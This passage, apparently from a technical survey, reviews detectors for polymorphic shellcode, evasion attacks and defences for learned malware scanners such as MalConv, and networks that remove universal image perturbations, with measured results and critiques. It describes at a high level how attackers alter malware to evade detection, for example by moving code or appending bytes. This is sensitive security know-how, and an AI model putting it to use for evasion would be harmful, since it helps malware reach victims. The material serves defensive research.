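A defender could also learn the check from very few examples. If the engine chooses each instruction independently and with equal probability, a learner that records byte values needs about 253 bytes on average to collect all 55. Three captured fillers would usually be enough, even though the pool has $10^{174}$ members.

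Real traffic is not uniformly random, so the figure of $10^{-67}$ is a poor guide to the false-positive rate. On Intel's 32-bit processors, for example, the instruction that adds one to a certain register has the same byte value as the letter A, so a harmless message containing a long run of that letter could pass the check. Only a measurement on real traffic can show how often this happens.

*STRIDE* (Akritidis, Markatos and colleagues, 2005) measured detection on 10,000 generated fillers of each of six types, and false alarms on harmless web requests from a local network of about 150 machines. Fnord, an existing detector that looks for long runs of listed one-byte instructions, raised almost no false alarms. But it caught none of the fillers that also used longer instructions, and only 55.4% of the one-byte fillers, because its list was incomplete. If a check requires every byte to be on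 the list, and the list lacks one of 58 equally likely instructions, only about 18% of 100-byte one-byte-instruction fillers will pass the check.

STRIDE, Akritidis and colleagues' own detector, tests what a filler has to do rather than which bytes it contains. It checks that valid code begins at every position where execution might enter, or at every fourth position if the program's memory layout allows entry only there. It caught every filler of all six types, with a false positive rate of 0.00027% when it looked for fillers of at least 130 bytes. They did not expect it to catch a seventh type, which rewrites itself while running.

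STRIDE's invariant comes from the filler's function, so a new engine cannot remove it as easily as it can remove CLET's string. But Song and colleagues note that attackers can often predict the exact location of the injected code on Windows machines and so leave out the filler. A filler detector then has nothing to detect, however well it generalises across fillers.

### Running network traffic in an emulator

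The decoder is harder to leave out. Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos (2007), in *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation*, test incoming traffic for signs of decoding. An emulator, a program that imitates a processor, runs the data as code from each possible starting position. Ordinary data usually fails quickly, for example because it contains an illegal instruction. A working decoder keeps running, determines its own location in memory and then reads the encrypted payload piece by piece.

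The detector raises an alarm if the code obtains its own memory address, reads that address back and then reads from at least 19 different places in the incoming data. These conditions do not depend on which instructions the decoder uses or their order.

Polychronakis and colleagues chose these conditions by experiment. They first tried a looser test that did not require the code to read its address back. Of 2,669,902 real streams of data sent to web and Windows services, only 13 showed any of the suspicious behaviour, with at most five reads. Of two million streams of random bytes, 81 produced more than six reads under the looser test, and one produced 416. When the test also required the code to read its address back, none produced more than six.

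They then used ten engines, including ADMmutate and CLET, to make 1,000 versions each of the same 128-byte shellcode. The emulator recovered the original code from all 10,000. The decoders made at least 32 reads, so any threshold from 7 to 31 would have separated them from the harmless and random data. ADMmutate's near-random bytes gave it no advantage here, because the emulator tests what the code does.

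The harmless data helped to set the rule, so the absence of false positives in that data is not an independent result. Even if it were, zero false alarms in 2.67 million streams is compatible with a true rate of about one in a million, which would mean about ten false alarms a day on a link carrying ten million streams daily. MITRE's *Byte Sequence Emulation*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, also warns that enough harmless data will eventually contain a suspicious sequence by chance.

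This detector also relies on an invariant that attackers can avoid, since shellcode can do harm without decrypting itself. Polychronakis and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses such code, as well as decoders that depend on the contents of the target's memory. A network sensor also cannot examine data inside an encrypted connection. The researchers expected these gaps to matter less in practice because encrypting shellcode also helps attackers avoid byte values that the target program would reject, such as zero. At the time, they had not seen an engine that varied its output by rewriting code alone.

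### Vulnerability signatures

Every attack on a given flaw has to trigger that flaw, whatever code it carries. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, define a signature by this requirement. Let $P$ be a program, $T(P,x)$ the sequence of instructions it executes on input $x$, and $c$ a condition that describes an unsafe event, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The inputs that exploit the flaw are

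$$L_{P,c}=\{x : T(P,x)\text{ satisfies }c\}.$$

A perfect signature would accept exactly this set without running $P$ on the input. By definition, it would cover the whole pool, including variants from engines that do not exist yet.

In an example from Brumley and colleagues, a program accepts a request of up to ten characters beginning with "g" or "G", skips any spaces and copies the web address that follows into a buffer that holds four characters. One captured attack has the five-character address "/AAAA". A learner that looks for common strings might pick out the repeated letter, which does not matter. By analysing the program, Brumley and colleagues find that an attack consists of a "g" or "G", then up to four spaces, then at least five characters that are not spaces. They need only one captured attack because the rest of the information comes from the program.

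The difficulty is that $L_{P,c}$ can be complicated. Brumley and colleagues compare three ways to write a signature:

| Form of the signature | Accuracy | Time to check an input |
|---|---|---|
| A program containing the steps that lead to the flaw | Can be exact | May have no limit, because of loops |
| A set of logical conditions on the input | Approximate where the program has loops | Always finishes |
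| A regular expression, a pattern for matching text | Lowest; cannot verify a checksum, for example | Fast |

They use Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of program analysis, to argue that only the first form can, in general, avoid both missed attacks and false positives. For the other two, they would rather miss some attacks than raise false positives.

A signature can also miss attacks because a program may reach the same flaw by many routes. Caballero, Liang and colleagues write that existing methods covered too few routes, so an attacker could often evade the resulting signatures by slightly changing the attack message. Their tool, Elcano, derives conditions that cover many of the routes.

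An attacker who faces a complete signature gains nothing by drawing another variant and has to find another flaw, which is usually much harder. The defender, however, needs a separate signature for each flaw. The analysis also requires a copy of the program, at least one captured attack and an exact description of the unsafe event. Polygraph's combinations of strings, described in the first section, approximate the same requirement using only captured traffic.

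### Attacks on four networks, 2007–2008

*An Empirical Study of Real-world Polymorphic Code Injection Attacks*, by Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, used an emulation detector to monitor live traffic at three European national research networks and one Greek educational network. Between March 2007 and October 2008, the detector captured about 1.28 million attacks on real machines. It had produced no false positives by the time of publication.

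The detector recorded each decoder as it ran. Polychronakis and colleagues grouped the decoders by their sequence of instructions, ignoring differences in encryption keys, memory addresses and choice of registers, and found only 41 distinct decoders. Their loops averaged 2.92 instructions, not counting the jump back to the start, and the longest had ten. Three of the 41 matched C4d, Jcadd and Fnstenv, the three engines that scored lowest in the measurements by Song and colleagues. None seemed to come from the more advanced engines that were already publicly available.

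Many attacks were exact copies of one another. Attacks within one malware family usually shared the same decoder and key, and differed only because the payload contained details such as a network address. Many of these attackers were therefore replaying a small pool of variants. The most elaborate case, a payload encrypted twice with two different decoders, appeared in three attacks.

The decrypted payloads also fell into 41 types, by coincidence, and performed seven kinds of task. The most common type, used in slightly less than half of the attacks, connected back to the attacker's machine, downloaded a program and ran it. Polychronakis and colleagues found 17 implementations of that task, so attackers had equivalent variants of the payload too. Different malware families often shared code. The attacks reached 26 network ports, each usually assigned to a particular service.

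Polychronakis and colleagues suggest that attackers were satisfied with simple methods because these still worked. The data give this some support. In the largest network, 116 of the 143 internal machines that launched attacks had also been attacked from outside, which suggests that some of those outside attacks succeeded. Less skilled attackers may also have copied existing code with small changes. Where keys did vary, attackers may have been avoiding forbidden byte values rather than trying to evade detection.

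The total number of attacks is less informative than it looks because one network supplied 97% of them, and its 143 attacking machines alone supplied about two thirds. The grouping also hides some variety, since an engine that only exchanged registers would count as a single decoder. An engine that inserted or reordered instructions would have produced many groups, so the low count is good evidence that such engines were rare among the detected attacks. The data exclude attacks the detector could not recognize, such as shellcode that does not decrypt itself.

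A blocklist of all 41 decoders would have covered every attack in the study, but it could only have been compiled in hindsight. A list compiled in the first few months would have missed any decoder that first appeared later, and the total does not show how many did. The study also cannot show what the attackers would have sent if such a blocklist had stopped their simple decoders. Polychronakis and colleagues thought that advanced engines might become common in shellcode, as similar tools already had for malware files.

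## Experiments on learned malware detectors

A malware file is typically thousands of times longer than a shellcode decoder, so an attacker has many more places to vary the code. Scanners often examine these files without running them, because this is quick and some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. A learned scanner of this kind reads either the raw bytes or statistics computed from them, and scores how malicious the file looks.

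### Allowed changes instead of a distance

Changing a single byte can stop a program from running, so the attacker can make only changes that preserve its behaviour. The size of the change matters much less than it does for images, because nobody looks at the bytes and a larger file works just as well for the attacker. The pool consists of every program that the allowed changes can produce.

This makes optimisation harder. On an image, an attacker can follow the gradient $g$ of the detector's loss, which shows how to change the input values to raise the loss fastest. On a program, that direction usually leads to bytes that do not run. Attackers instead generate changes that they know to be safe, and keep those that point roughly the right way. If a change moves the detector's numerical representation of the program from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the loss becomes

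$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle ,$$

so they keep the change when $\langle g,\delta\rangle>0$.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied three attacks on MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's bytes. One attack rewrites instructions without changing their effect. Another moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. The third appends bytes that never run. On unaltered files, MalConv caught 96% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attackers who knew the network's parameters altered 100 malicious programs that MalConv had confidently detected. After the changes, 26% of the programs evaded detection when the attack rewrote instructions, 90% when it moved code, and 84% when it appended bytes.

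### Transfer between detectors

An attacker may not know which detector a victim uses, or may face several at once. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether variants made to evade one detector also evade others. The study used 3,362 malicious and 1,564 harmless Windows programs and three detectors. The two learned detectors were MalConv and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on statistics such as byte frequencies and readable strings. The third, ssdeep, stores short fingerprints of known files and looks for near matches. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught before and after modification.

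| Detector under attack | Caught by MalConv | Caught by the random forest | Caught by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2,765 programs) | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest (1,148 programs) | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep (1,889 programs) | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

Each attack was most effective against the detector it targeted. Salman and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' different inputs, and note that earlier work found that attacks transferred between models that used the same features.

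Several details weaken the comparison. ssdeep was guaranteed to score 100% because its database already held the fingerprints of the test files. The attack software also failed to finish many programs, and finished only 34% of the malware when it targeted the random forest. MalConv's exact match in the second row also looks odd, because its detection rate on 606 of the same programs rose from 75.7% to 89.3%.

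Salman and colleagues then combined the three detectors, using the 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that all three attacks had processed.

| Detectors that must agree | Unaltered malware caught | Caught after attack on MalConv | Caught after attack on the random forest | Caught after attack on ssdeep | Unaltered harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 39.6% |
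| Any two | 94.4% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 54.3% | 1.0% |
| All three | 54.1% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% | 0% |

They recommend the two-out-of-three rule. It worked well against the attack on the random forest, but missed almost half of the malware altered to evade ssdeep. The false positive rate of 1.0% comes from one program out of 101, too small a sample to show whether the rule would be usable on a computer with thousands of files. More importantly, no attack targeted the combination. An attacker who knew the voting rule could look for changes that fool two detectors at once.

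Salman and colleagues expect such an attacker to alter the program so heavily that the changes become recognisable. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell altered programs from originals. It caught 99.8% of the programs altered to evade MalConv, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It caught only 71% of programs with rewritten instructions, with a false positive rate of 30%. Among these, it caught all of the 20 most heavily altered but did no better than chance on the 20 least altered.

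They suspect that the do-nothing instructions revealed which code had been moved. If so, the classifier learned an artefact of one generator, and filling the gaps differently might defeat it. A scanner also cannot treat every altered program as malicious, because researchers originally developed both kinds of change to protect ordinary software from attack.

Tests on commercial scanners gave some support to voting. Salman and colleagues submitted the 707 programs and their variants to VirusTotal, a service that passes each file to between 51 and 72 scanners. Fewer scanners flagged the altered malware, but more than half still flagged nearly all of it. These attacks did not target the commercial scanners either.

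### Harmless programs that look malicious

An attacker can also push a detector towards false alarms. When Salman and colleagues altered the 101 harmless programs to look malicious to MalConv, the two-out-of-three rule flagged 64 of them. Ordinary programs contain no such changes, so this rate does not apply to normal use. But an attacker who distributed altered copies of popular software could make users distrust their scanner.

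Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, adapted seven existing generators to alter harmless programs so that detectors misclassify them. They found that these programs fooled detectors about as often as altered malware did, and did more damage when they entered a detector's training data. A defender who retrains on captured files therefore has to check where those files came from and whether their labels are right.

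### Training on transformed programs

Adversarial training on programs takes a lot of computation because each altered program has to keep working. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data with the full rewriting attack would take about 31 years on a single processor. They limited each training attack to ten rounds, improved their code and spread the work over more than 140 processes, which cut a pass to between one and ten days. Each training batch was half original programs and half altered ones. They then tested each trained network against attacks of up to 200 rounds.

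Training on random changes gave little protection. Training on randomly moved code reduced the success of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on moves chosen to fool the current network reduced it to 13%. For the byte-appending attack, random training reduced success from 84% to 79%, and training on chosen bytes reduced it to 30%. Training on random rewrites did not help. A defender who only samples from the generator therefore learns little about the variants an optimising attacker will pick, even though they come from the same pool.

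A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), compared the most robust network from each kind of training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when it could enlarge the file by up to 5% by moving code or appending bytes. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

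| Training examples | Rewriting succeeds | Moving code succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Rewritten instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| Blocks of misleading bytes (GreedyBlock) | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

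Training against one attack protected unevenly against the others. A network trained on rewritten instructions remained almost defenceless against appended bytes. Training on moved code helped more against the other attacks, perhaps because the do-nothing instructions and the appended bytes both form blocks chosen to mislead the network.

Lucas and colleagues tested the network trained on all three attacks against changes not used in its training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It classified 49% of the altered programs correctly, compared with 23% for the original network. Several of these changes broke some programs, so the test may overstate how many working variants an attacker would get.

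The variety of original programs also matters. Lucas and colleagues used 126,009 programs that their tools could alter, and warned that a network trained on many variants of a few programs could memorise bytes that the generator never changes. It would then recognise any variant of those programs but still fail on new malware.

GreedyBlock, in the last row, saves computing time by not making working variants. It finds the parts of a file that most affect the network's decision and overwrites them with blocks of bytes chosen to make the network misclassify the file. The resulting file usually cannot run, but the defender only needs it for training. Training also hides random parts of the input so that the network does not rely on a few bytes. This training took about 11 days of computing time, compared with 173 for training on all three attacks.

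The success rate of the strongest attack fell to 17%, even though GreedyBlock used none of the three generators in training. This is the best evidence here that protection can carry over to unseen generators. The figure is probably optimistic, because Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 trained versions by their results against these attacks on the same 100 programs. They had also designed the blocks to resemble moved code and appended bytes.

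### Scores that an attacker can only raise

Adversarial training guarantees nothing, even against changes that appeared in training. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, describe detectors whose score the attacker can only raise. Write $\phi(P)$ for the list of features of a program $P$, $f$ for the function that turns the features into a score, and $P\preceq_M P'$ if the allowed changes can turn $P$ into $P'$. The detector needs two properties:

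$$P\preceq_M P'\;\Rightarrow\;\phi(P)\le\phi(P'),\qquad u\le v\;\Rightarrow\; f(u)\le f(v).$$

The comparison between lists applies to every entry, so the first property means that no allowed change lowers any feature. The second makes $f$ monotonic, which means it never falls when a feature rises. Together they ensure that a program above the detection threshold stays above it, however many allowed changes the attacker makes.

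Common features often do not meet the first condition. For example, adding text to a program lowers the proportion of every character that the new text does not contain. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic function of suitably processed features. But the detector's own score can serve as the processed feature, so the proof does not show how to find a good detector.

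The ERDALT system tries to learn the processing. It first combines the features linearly, then feeds the results into a monotonic neural network. Training pushes the linear step to give zero or a positive number for every feature change seen in example attacks.

Suppose that functions A and B do the same job, and the features $a$ and $b$ count a program's calls to each. The attacker can replace either function with the other or add unused calls. Each step changes $(a,b)$ by $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A linear score $w_A a+w_B b$ never falls under these changes only if

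$$w_B\ge w_A,\qquad w_A\ge w_B,\qquad w_A\ge 0,\qquad w_B\ge 0 .$$

The weights must therefore be equal, and the simplest choice is $a+b$. The table compares a detector that flags $a\ge5$ with one that flags $a+b\ge5$.

| Program | $a$ | $b$ | Rule $a\ge5$ | Rule $a+b\ge5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 6 | 1 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Three calls to A replaced by B | 3 | 4 | Missed | Flagged |
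| Three calls to A replaced by an uncounted function C | 3 | 1 | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless program | 2 | 1 | Passed | Passed |
| The same harmless program with two unused calls to A | 4 | 1 | Passed | Flagged |

The sum resists any number of swaps between A and B, but fails once the attacker finds function C. It also gives no protection if the original malware scores below 5. The final row shows that a monotonic detector can make false alarms easier to cause, because additions can only make a program look more malicious.

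For the general case, let $L$ be the linear step and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ the feature changes caused by the attacker's successive steps. Then

$$L(\phi(P'))-L(\phi(P))=\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\delta_i)\ge 0 .$$

This guarantee holds only if the list of possible feature changes is complete and finite. In the experiments, ERDALT learned from 1,033 attack examples, so Gimenez and colleagues call the trained detector only empirically robust.

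The detectors' training set had 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 harmless programs. The test set had 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families and 4,611 harmless programs. Robustness was measured by running eight attacks on each of 200 detected programs. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Defence | Model | AUC | Programs still detected after all eight attacks |
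|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network only | Neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear step only | Neural network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| Features that the example attacks could lower removed | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 features chosen by hand | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |

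The monotonic network alone made results worse, because an attacker could still lower its feature values. Adding the linear step improved both measures. But a random forest without the vulnerable features beat ERDALT on both, so learning to combine those features had no advantage over removing them here. Ordinary adversarial training of a random forest gave an AUC of 97.6% and stopped about 95% of attacks.

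A full guarantee can worsen detection, as the AUC of 69.0% in the last row shows. A monotonic detector cannot use anything an attacker might add as evidence that a program is harmless, so it loses useful information.

The attacks all came from one software package, so the results provide little evidence about performance against unseen generators. Even with a perfect score on 200 programs, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how much malware ERDALT would catch at the 0.1% false positive rate used in the MalConv experiments.

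### Voting over shortened copies

A different guarantee covers edits of any kind, up to a limited number. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a program and deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability $p$. A classifier trained on programs shortened in this way labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the final one. The copies do not need to run, because the classifier only reads them.

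To see why this helps, suppose that an attacker inserts or replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the copy then contains no trace of the attack. If a share $\mu$ of the copies of the original program received the label "malware", the attack can lower that share by at most $1-p^r$. The majority therefore cannot change if

$$\mu-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(\tfrac32-\mu)}{\log p}.$$

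Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. With $p=0.995$ and $\mu=0.95$, the limit is 119 bytes. A unanimous vote raises it to only 138 bytes, although each copy keeps one byte in 200.

On Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, RS-Del with $p=0.995$ classified 96.5% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary MalConv. The median guarantee was 137 bytes, almost the maximum that the formula allows at this setting, so a better classifier could hardly increase it. Raising $p$ to 0.999 increased the median to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. Results were worse on a second collection, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% with a median guarantee of only 68 bytes.

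A defender can obtain a larger guarantee for malware by requiring fewer votes to flag a file. On Sleipnir2, this raised the median guarantee for malware to as much as 582 bytes without lowering overall accuracy, but weakened the guarantee that harmless files will keep their label. This is usually a good trade, since most attackers want to hide malware. All these guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the detector estimates the vote from a finite number of copies.

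Such a limit is large compared with the number of bytes that trigger some handwritten detection rules. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of rules on a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a small edit. But the limit is small compared with the changes made in the attacks on MalConv. The median of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a file's size, while the code-moving and appending attacks could add 1% to 5%.

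Huang and colleagues also tested RS-Del against six published attacks, four of which made changes well beyond the guaranteed distance. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, and reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack by 20 percentage points. This extra protection was observed in tests and is not guaranteed, so a stronger attack could remove it.

In the example with functions A, B and C, the two guarantees cover different changes. Swapping A for B throughout a large program would leave the sum $a+b$ unchanged, but could change thousands of bytes, far more than RS-Del's limit. Replacing three calls with function C defeats the defence based on that sum, but might be within RS-Del's limit because it might change only a few dozen bytes.

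## Experiments on networks that remove universal perturbations

Deleting random bytes can erase an attack that occupies only a small part of a file. A universal perturbation alters almost every pixel, so part of it would remain in any pixels the defence kept. A remover for images therefore needs some knowledge of the pattern. In 2017, Akhtar and colleagues trained a network to learn it from examples, and described this as the first defence built specifically for universal perturbations. Later removers work better, but this one's successes and failures show what such a network learns from a pool of examples.

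### The remover and its detector

The remover, called a Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), is the rectifier $R$ from the first section, trained in front of a frozen classifier. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and returns one of the same size. It has five residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers whose input is added back to their output. The training gradient passes back through the classifier, so the remover learns to correct whatever misleads that classifier. An operator can add the remover to a network already in use without changing the network.

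Applying the remover to images that needed no correction sometimes lowered the image classifier's accuracy by 1–2%. Akhtar and colleagues therefore added a detector that examines the difference $x-R(x)$ between an image $x$ and the remover's output $R(x)$. They convert this difference to greyscale and apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A support vector machine, a simple two-class classifier, then uses the strengths of these waves, on a logarithmic scale, to decide whether to flag the image. If it does, the image classifier receives $R(x)$; otherwise it receives $x$. Because the detector relies on what the remover changed, it will probably also miss any perturbation that the remover leaves intact.

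### Twenty real perturbations extended to 250

For each of three classifiers (CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet), Akhtar and colleagues used the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to make 25 perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10 and 25 with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000. They required the normalised dot product of any two perturbations in the same group to be at most 0.15. They used 20 from each group for training and kept five for testing.

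Twenty perturbations are few for training a network, and the search algorithm was too slow to produce more than about a hundred, so the researchers made synthetic ones by combining the real ones. For the $\ell_\infty$ group, the procedure starts from zero and repeatedly picks a real perturbation at random, scales it to unit length and adds a random positive multiple of it. It stops when the largest change to any pixel value reaches 10, and keeps the result if its $\ell_2$ length is at least the average for the real ones. This extended each training set to 250 perturbations.

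Every synthetic perturbation has the form

$$v_s=\sum_{i=1}^{20} c_i\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|_2},\qquad c_i\ge 0,$$

so the 250 patterns span no more dimensions than the original 20. The synthetic ones fooled the classifiers less often than the real ones, but they did speed up training and improve the remover.

The test used 10,000 new images, each with an even chance of receiving one of the five held-out perturbations. These perturbations came from the generator used in training.

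### The defence rate and the results

The main measure compares accuracy on this mixed test set with accuracy on the same images when all are clean:

$$\text{defence rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the defence, half the images perturbed}}{\text{accuracy without the defence, all images clean}}.$$

The defence rate is measured on a set of images of which half are clean, and a classifier with no defence still labels those as well as ever, so the rate is not the percentage of attacks stopped. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) reports between 59.6% and 69.1% on an equivalent scale for five undefended networks under $\ell_\infty$ attack. If a defence does not reduce accuracy on the clean half, a rate of $D$ means that accuracy on the perturbed half is $2D-1$ times its normal level. A rate of 97.5% then corresponds to 95%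 of normal accuracy on the perturbed images, and a rate of 75% to only 50%.

The table gives Akhtar and colleagues' results for perturbations computed against the defended classifier. "Same norm" means that the training and test perturbations had the same type of limit.

| Classifier | Test perturbations | Detector accuracy, same norm | Detector accuracy, other norm | Defence rate, same norm | Defence rate, other norm |
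|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | $\ell_2$ | 94.6% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| GoogLeNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 98.5% | 81.3% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| CaffeNet | $\ell_2$ | 98.1% | 84.2% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| CaffeNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 97.8% | 97.9% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| VGG-F | $\ell_2$ | 92.5% | 92.5% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| VGG-F | $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 93.7% |

The removers clearly did more than memorise their training patterns. The result held for six groups of five test perturbations, so the removers are unlikely to fail on a large share of the perturbations from this generator. One group alone would be weak evidence, because a remover that failed on a fifth of the pool would still succeed on all five random draws about a third of the time.

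A stricter version of the test used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly when clean. The best rate fell from 97.5% to 94.9%, and the lowest rate in the table, for VGG-F, fell from 90.0% to 85.9%. The looser test probably gives higher figures because an image that was mislabelled when clean can later be labelled correctly by luck.

For GoogLeNet, training the detector on $\ell_2$ instead of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered its accuracy on the $\ell_\infty$ type from 98.5% to 81.3%, but the defence rate fell by only about two points. This suggests that many of the detector's errors were false alarms. If they had all been missed attacks, 37% of the perturbed images would have reached the classifier uncorrected, and the defence rate would probably have been below 85%. False alarms do little damage here because the remover barely harms clean images, but the same detector would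 be much less useful in a system that rejected every flagged image.

Performance fell further when a remover trained for one network was tested on another network's perturbations. The GoogLeNet remover had a defence rate of 77.3% on CaffeNet's $\ell_2$ perturbations and 73.8% on its $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Borkar and colleagues report 67.7% and 59.6% for CaffeNet with no defence, so the GoogLeNet remover recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

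Akhtar and colleagues suggested that a remover made for one network works on another to the extent that perturbations made for the first also work on the second. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published figures for perturbations transferred between networks, and these fit the idea, though there are only three pairs of networks to compare. Each cell in the table below gives the results for both directions of transfer, and both columns are for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

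| Pair of networks | Labels changed by the other network's perturbation | Defence rate with the other network's remover |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet and VGG-F | 72% and 74% | 89% and 94% |
| CaffeNet and GoogLeNet | 44% and 48% | 74% and 85% |
| VGG-F and GoogLeNet | 46% and 48% | 75% and 88% |

CaffeNet and VGG-F have similar architectures. Their perturbations seem more similar to each other than to GoogLeNet's, and a remover trained on one network's perturbations works better on the other's.

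### How different the perturbations were

Akhtar and colleagues limited dot products between their perturbations to 0.15 to ensure that the perturbations were "significantly different from each other". This limit excludes near copies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the perturbations lie in a shared subspace, a small set of directions from which all of them can be built.

The Welch bound, which *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (2011) states as a theorem, gives the least overlap that a set of vectors can have. For $N$ vectors of unit length in $M$ dimensions,

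$$\max_{i\neq j}\,|\langle v_i,v_j\rangle|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}}.$$

Suppose that the limit of 0.15 applied to absolute values. With $N=25$, the bound requires

$$25-M\;\le\;0.15^2\times 24\,M=0.54\,M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\ge\frac{25}{1.54}\approx 16.2 .$$

The 25 perturbations therefore need at least 17 dimensions, out of the 150,528 in an image. If the limit applies only to positive products, 13 dimensions are enough, because the two directions along each of 13 axes give 26 vectors with no positive products between them.

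These minimums assume a carefully arranged set of perturbations. If the perturbations pointed in random directions within their subspace, a typical dot product would be about $1/\sqrt{M}$, and keeping the dot products of all 300 pairs below 0.15 would take roughly 400 dimensions, which is still under 0.3% of the space.

Low similarity does not even prove that a test perturbation contains anything new. Take 20 training perturbations of equal length in which every pair has a dot product of −0.029, and add them together. The normalised dot product of the sum with each of the 20 is

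$$\sqrt{\frac{1-19\times0.029}{20}}\approx0.15 .$$

The sum would therefore just about satisfy the limit, even though it is a plain combination of the training patterns and the synthetic procedure could have produced it. Nothing indicates that the real test perturbations were like this, but the dot products cannot rule it out.

There are independent reasons to expect a shared subspace. The smallest change that moves an image across a classifier's decision boundary is perpendicular to that boundary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the discoverers of universal perturbations proposed that a subspace of few dimensions contains directions roughly perpendicular to the boundary near most natural images, and that the search algorithm finds its perturbations there. The discoverers later added that the boundary curves in a similar way near many images along certain shared directions. Akhtar and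 colleagues relied on this theory to build their synthetic perturbations, and regarded the patterns' ability to fool the classifiers as support for it. This support is modest, since the two synthetic examples they show had dot products of 0.71 and 0.83 with their nearest real perturbation and may have worked mainly because each contained a large share of one real pattern.

Another explanation is that a universal perturbation carries features of its own, which dominate those of the image. Zhang and colleagues describe evidence for this, and evidence that deep networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns. A perturbation made to produce the label "sea lion" can look like a sea lion. If this explanation is right, variants could share a texture or a range of frequencies without lying in a small linear subspace.

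Either kind of shared structure would explain why the remover handled unseen variants, but the remover could also have learned an artefact of the search algorithm. The tests described so far cannot distinguish between these explanations, because that algorithm produced all the perturbations.

### Secrecy

The remover and the classifier together form one differentiable network, so anyone who has both can compute a universal perturbation against the pair. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and proposed keeping the remover secret. They added that their detector would also detect stronger perturbations more easily.

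Borkar and colleagues tested the defence without secrecy by giving the attacker the gradients of both the remover and CaffeNet, then running the original search algorithm again with the same budget. The new perturbation changed the label of 87% of images, compared with about 90% for CaffeNet with no defence. The remover had evidently learned to take out something that was not necessary for an attack, like the "rok" in the toy example when it is only an artefact. The test did not include the remover's detector, so it does not show whether the detector would have noticed the new perturbation.

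The results for larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets bear on the claim about stronger perturbations. When the budget rose from 10 to 15, the remover with its detector scored 60.4% on CaffeNet, compared with 54.3% for no defence. At 25, where the perturbation becomes visible, the scores were 52.6% and 51.9%. Detecting a stronger perturbation does not help if the system can only pass the image to a remover that cannot correct it.

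The defender would also have to keep more than the remover's weights secret, because the training method is public and an attacker with the same classifier could train a similar remover and attack that. It is an open question how well such an attack would work against the original remover.

### Selective feature regeneration

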